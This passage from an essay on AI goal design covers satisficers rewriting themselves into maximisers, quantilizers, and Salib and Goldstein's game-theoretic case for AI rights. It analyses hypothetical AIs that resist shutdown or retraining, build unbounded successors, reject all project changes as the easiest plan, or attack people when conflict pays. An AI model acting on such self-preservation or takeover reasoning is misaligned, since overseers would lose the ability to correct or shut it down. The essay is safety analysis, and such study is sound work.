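Other agents wouldn't use the hack because they care about outcomes rather than a signal. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes agents that judge a plan by what their model of the world predicts, instead of by what they will observe. Such an agent would see that covering the camera leaves the world as it was. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips to exist would expect fewer of them if it gave itself an easier goal, so the change would be a mistake by its current goal. Hibbard's design needs an accurate model of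 the world, though, and he remarks that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The Lebowski theorem therefore applies only to agents that value the signal itself. Some current models seem to want to please a grader, which is different from valuing the signal.

### When "good enough" is not modest

A maximiser is an agent that chooses the plan with the highest expected score. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, which sounds much safer. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer that aims for an expected nine paperclips. It meets this goal once it is 90% sure it has made ten, so it doesn't need to turn the universe into paperclips.

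But a 10% chance of 90 paperclips also gives an expected nine, so this agent would accept a reckless gamble. We could prevent that by giving no credit for any paperclip beyond the ninth, which would make the gamble worth only 0.9. The agent would then always have a reason to become a little surer that it had nine, and might count them obsessively.

Armstrong's main objection is that a satisficer's easiest way to meet its target may be to turn itself into a maximiser, if its own plan is complicated and rewriting its code is simple. A maximiser will do at least as well by the satisficer's standard as another satisficer would, unless somebody penalises maximisers. Bostrom has likewise objected that a plan can be good enough without being one a person would consider reasonable.

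A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises the average to nine, her target.

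Others replied that Sally could decide in advance to refuse the nine, without rewriting anything. That is true, but then she already acts like a maximiser in this game. Another commenter asked why a satisficer that was already above its target would change. It would have no need to, although nothing in its goal would prevent it. When several plans are good enough, the goal doesn't determine which one to choose, so the agent needs some way to break the tie.

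Always taking the easiest sufficient plan is one way to break it, and not a safe one. Suppose that a coding agent wants a 99% chance that a project will stay free of errors for a year, and that each of these plans would achieve it:

| Plan | Work for the agent |
|---|---|
| Check every change that people propose | 2,000 hours |
| Build a successor that pursues the same goal without any limit on resources | 50 hours |
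| Reject every change | 1 hour |

The easiest plan makes the project useless to its owners. If they insisted that the agent accept changes, the easiest remaining plan would be to build the successor, which could be much more dangerous than the agent.

Yudkowsky makes a simpler objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Developers want AI that can solve hard problems, and training on hard problems teaches persistence. So an easygoing AI might be harmless, but that would not make the next one harmless.

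### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the same institute, proposed a different kind of limit in a design called the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. A maximiser might cause a crash if that raised its profits, because nobody had told it that crashes matter.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability that a process people consider fairly safe, such as a human trader, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q* and picks one at random, weighted by the original probabilities. With *q* = 1%, it acts as the trader would in the best 1% of cases.

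Keeping only the top 1% can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it was before. For any cost that is never negative, this gives the bound

expected cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

The developers don't have to know which plans would do harm. Suppose one human engineer in 100,000 would respond to a faulty program by building a successor without limits. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% would choose that plan at most once in 1,000 decisions, even if it had the highest score, whereas a maximiser would in that case choose it every time.

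The same arithmetic limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If only one engineer in 100,000 would think of a brilliant repair, the quantilizer would also find it at most once in 1,000 decisions. *Explained Simply*, a short introduction to quantilizers, describes this as trading some capability for safety. Developers can choose a smaller *q* to get better results, but at *q* = 0.001% the bound in this example rises to 100% and no longer gives any protection. Risk also accumulates across decisions, so if each of 1,000 independent decisions carried the full risk of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. And if the base distribution includes a common but harmful habit, such as skipping tests, the quantilizer may well keep it.

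A quantilizer is safer because it stays close to ordinary behaviour rather than looking for the easiest path. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes another approach, in which an agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. This removes the reward for overshooting on average, but the target alone doesn't rule out gambles. If the target is 10 paperclips, an even chance of 0 or 20 meets it.

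### Would trade be easier than conflict?

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world because people would resist and might win. It could make modest demands instead. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, examine when such an arrangement could last. They consider AI systems that have goals different from ours, can reason about what people will do, and are strong enough that they might win a conflict but can't be sure of it.

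Under present law, the company that owns such a system may switch it off or retrain it, and has good reason to if another system would serve it better. The AI has reason to prevent this, because it couldn't pursue its goals afterwards. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following payoffs, giving the AI's first:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
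| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

"Attack" here includes shutting the AI down. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Protecting AI systems from shutdown might not solve the problem, because people would still want the AI to work for them. It would obey only if obeying gave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and people would need more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 to divide, but not if a one-sided attack used up a little more and left only 3,999. The AI might also doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

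Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, after 1,667 exchanges it has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

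This assumes that the trading continues. If each exchange is followed by another with probability *g*, as with the tasks in the earlier tool-writing example, a gain of 3 per exchange gives an expected total of 3/(1 − *g*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *g* is above 99.94%. Salib and Goldstein leave out such discounting and say that including it would generally mean that more exchanges are needed, but if *g* is too low, no number of exchanges is enough. Their figures are only illustrative, and with a gain of 300 per exchange, *g* would have to exceed 94%.

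Trade also doesn't remove the danger that each side will attack because it expects the other to. Suppose that lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side. An AI that expects people to trade should trade too, but one that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. In this example, the AI should trade only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to trade. If trade were worth 10,000, it would need to be only about 17% sure.

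The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks giving AI systems rights would be a huge mistake, because people might lose the right to shut them down. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, which quotes him, replies that the law often balances one group's rights against another's. Salib and Goldstein's proposal does need to give AIs some protection from being shut down, since an AI can't benefit from a contract if the other party may destroy it at will.

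### The price of leaving people alone

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument fails if AI systems become strong enough to defeat people reliably, or if people no longer have anything to offer. But they think human work could stay valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at everything, an AI's time might be worth so much that it would rather pay people to do the less valuable tasks.

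Yudkowsky accepts the economics but denies that it protects anyone. In his example, two countries each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. By trading, the more productive country saves 1 of its 26 hours of work, and the other saves 5 of its 50. But this calculation applies only if both countries continue to exist. If the stronger one could save two hours by taking its neighbour's land, it would gain more from conquest than from trade. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of feeding them.

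He also replies to people who think that a superintelligent AI would spare the Earth because the solar system has so much else to offer. An AI that collected all the Sun's light would lose about 0.000000045% of it by letting the Earth have its share. That is about the same fraction as $77 out of $170 billion, and a person with that much money doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to give up even this much light. In the discussion of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a critic agrees with that conclusion for an AI that doesn't care at all, but says that if it cared even slightly, it would matter a great deal that the loss is so small.

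A simple calculation shows how these considerations combine. Let *V* be what an agent would gain by winning a conflict, *p* its chance of winning and *c* what the conflict would cost it, including effort. If it gains nothing by losing, conflict is worth

*p* × *V* − *c*.

| Agent | *p* | *V* | *c* | Value of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might well lose | 0.6 | 100 | 15 | 45 |
| Almost sure to win, at little cost | 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 93 |
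| The same, but with a modest goal | 0.95 | 10 | 2 | 7.5 |
| The same as the second, but dislikes effort | 0.95 | 100 | 62 | 33 |

The first agent should prefer any settlement that gives it more than 45. If people would also lose 15 from conflict, then conflict is worth 40 − 15 = 25 to them, so both sides would be better off with any division of the 100 that gives the agent between 45 and 75. The second agent would want at least 93. If people would lose 2 from conflict, they should accept as little as 3, so a settlement is still possible but would leave them no more than 7.

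A settlement can also break down as an agent becomes stronger. If the first agent accepts 60 and later becomes as strong as the second, it would do better to fight. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still can. Salib and Goldstein think growing gains from trade could keep both sides at peace, but those gains would have to grow as fast as the agent's advantage.

Every agent in the table could be taking the easiest path to what it wants, even though some bargain and others go to war. So we can't tell whether an agent's easiest path is harmless to people without knowing its goals, power and alternatives.
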